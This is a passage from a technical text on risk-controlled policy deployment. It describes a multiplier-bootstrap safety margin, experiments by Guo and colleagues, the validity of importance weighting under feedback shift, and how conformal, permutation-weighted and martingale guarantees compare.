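1. For each candidate, compute every episode's contribution to the error, $p_i(L_i - \hat\ell)$, where $L_i$ is the loss and $\hat\ell$ the candidate's estimated risk.
2. Multiply each contribution by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same numbers for all candidates, and add them up.
3. Record the largest total among the candidates.
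4. Repeat this many times, and take the value that the largest total exceeds in a share $\delta$ of the repetitions.
5. Add this value to every estimated risk, and allow only candidates that remain within the limit. If there are none, run a known safe policy.

An ordinary bootstrap would resample the episodes and lose the order in which the policies reacted to them. The shared random numbers preserve the correlation between the candidates' errors, so the margin can be narrower than when the operator divides delta among the candidates. For a single candidate, the margin is close to that of a normal test, 1.65 standard errors at a delta of 0.05.

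The method also shares the main weakness of a normal test. Its guarantee holds only as the data grow, and it requires the behavior policies to converge to one fixed reference policy. In the running example, the average policy over both batches takes "new" with probability 0.3 after an approval and 0.1 otherwise. If approval decisions like this one remain random as batches grow, as they can when a policy's value equals the threshold, the behavior policies have no single reference policy to converge to.

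The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite family of candidates, but the algorithm trains a new policy each round and keeps all its calibration data. As in Daedalus2, the calibration data can therefore influence later candidates even with a training and test split, and the theorem does not cover this case.

Guo and colleagues ran four experiments, two of them with feedback from data to policies.

| Task | Risk and limit | Delta | Repetitions | Feedback |
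|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missed cancers, 0.04 | 0.1 | 500 | Yes |
| Choosing one of six stocks | Picking the worst stock, 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 | Yes |
| Safety questions for a language model | Errors among answered questions, 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 | No, the model versions were fixed in advance |
| Filtering medical claims | False claims among those kept, several limits | 0.2 | 1,000 | No, one fixed dataset |

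The method met its target in all four tasks. In the first three, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared, although it earned less reward than the others for cancer diagnosis and safety questions. The medical task used 4,805 answers containing 81,196 claims. Learn Then Test, a method with finite-sample guarantees, also met the target on this task but kept fewer true claims.

Learn Then Test assumes independent data and does not account for policy changes. On the safety questions, it stayed within the limit when the initial model supplied 512 or 1,024 calibration answers. With 4,096, it exceeded the limit in later rounds because most of its data came from an outdated model. The new method stayed within the limit in all three cases.

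Another comparison used a Hoeffding-style margin with the new weights. It stayed within the limit in nearly 100% of runs even when delta allowed 40% to fail. None of the experiments included a variance-based martingale bound or a betting test, which would have been closer competitors.

### Whether importance weighting is invalid

Weighted returns are unbiased for a candidate fixed in advance, no matter how the behavior policies react to earlier results. In the three-action example, plain weights average exactly 0.5, as do the exact permutation weights. Guo and colleagues nonetheless write that the usual importance weighting "may be invalid" under feedback covariate shift, because it ignores how later data depend on earlier data.

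The two statements concern different uses of the weights. A conformal argument needs the probability that each episode came last, given the whole collection of episodes. Ordinary weights divided by their sum provide this when one policy collected the data, but not when later policies depended on earlier episodes, so a conformal guarantee built on them can fail in that case. A martingale bound needs only the next term to have the correct mean given the past, which the logged action probability is enough to ensure.

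Importance weighting can also fail for reasons covered earlier, such as a candidate chosen from the same data or a margin that assumes independence. Permuting the data does not by itself remove these problems. The high-probability proof of Guo and colleagues also relies on martingales. It shows that, for large samples, the Sinkhorn weights are close to the candidate's action probability divided by an average of the behavior policies' probabilities for that action. The estimation error is then a sum of martingale differences plus a remainder that vanishes as the policies settle.

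Lower variance is a better argument for the new weights. In the breast cancer experiment, they had less variance and less bias than ordinary weights divided by their sum. The accompanying theorem is weaker than this result because it compares only upper bounds on the two variances. It also assumes that the permutation weights are no more spread out than the policies' action probabilities, which held in 97% of the cases checked.

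### What each guarantee covers

| | Conformal Policy Control | Guo and colleagues | Martingale safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Expected loss of the next deployment | Probability that the next policy's risk exceeds the limit | Probability of approving a candidate whose value is below the threshold |
| Amount of data | Any, with an added stability term | Guaranteed only in the limit | Any |
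| Weights | Exact in the theorem, a mixture in practice | Sinkhorn approximation | Logged probability of the chosen action |
| Choice of candidate | Dial set with the calibration data | Any from a fixed, finite family | Fixed before the episodes that count, or corrected for the search |
| Repeated use | Each deployment separately | Each round separately | All times at once with a confidence sequence, for one candidate |

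In an unchanging environment, a policy's expected loss on its next deployment is 1 minus its long-run value. If outside conditions drift, the situation probabilities no longer cancel when the data are reordered, so the simple permutation weights are wrong. A martingale bound can still cover the candidate's average value over the period.

Conformal Policy Control suits an operator who deploys many policies, can tolerate individual violations and cares about the average violation rate, such as a chemist who discards infeasible molecules. It does not suit a hospital approving one treatment policy for thousands of patients, because a single bad choice affects all of them. The hospital could still use the dial to propose a cautious candidate, then test it on fresh episodes with a martingale bound.

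All these methods need action probabilities, which a deterministic controller does not provide in a useful form. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) study such controllers for physical systems in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. A controller's safety margin depends on how wrong its model of the system has been, but changing the margin changes where the system goes and therefore how wrong the model is. In one example, the controller that collects the data is always safe, but a new controller with a margin computed from those data can leave the safe region. They limit how much the model error can grow with each update and widen the margin to allow for it, instead of reweighting the data. This requires knowing how strongly the system's path responds to a change of controller.
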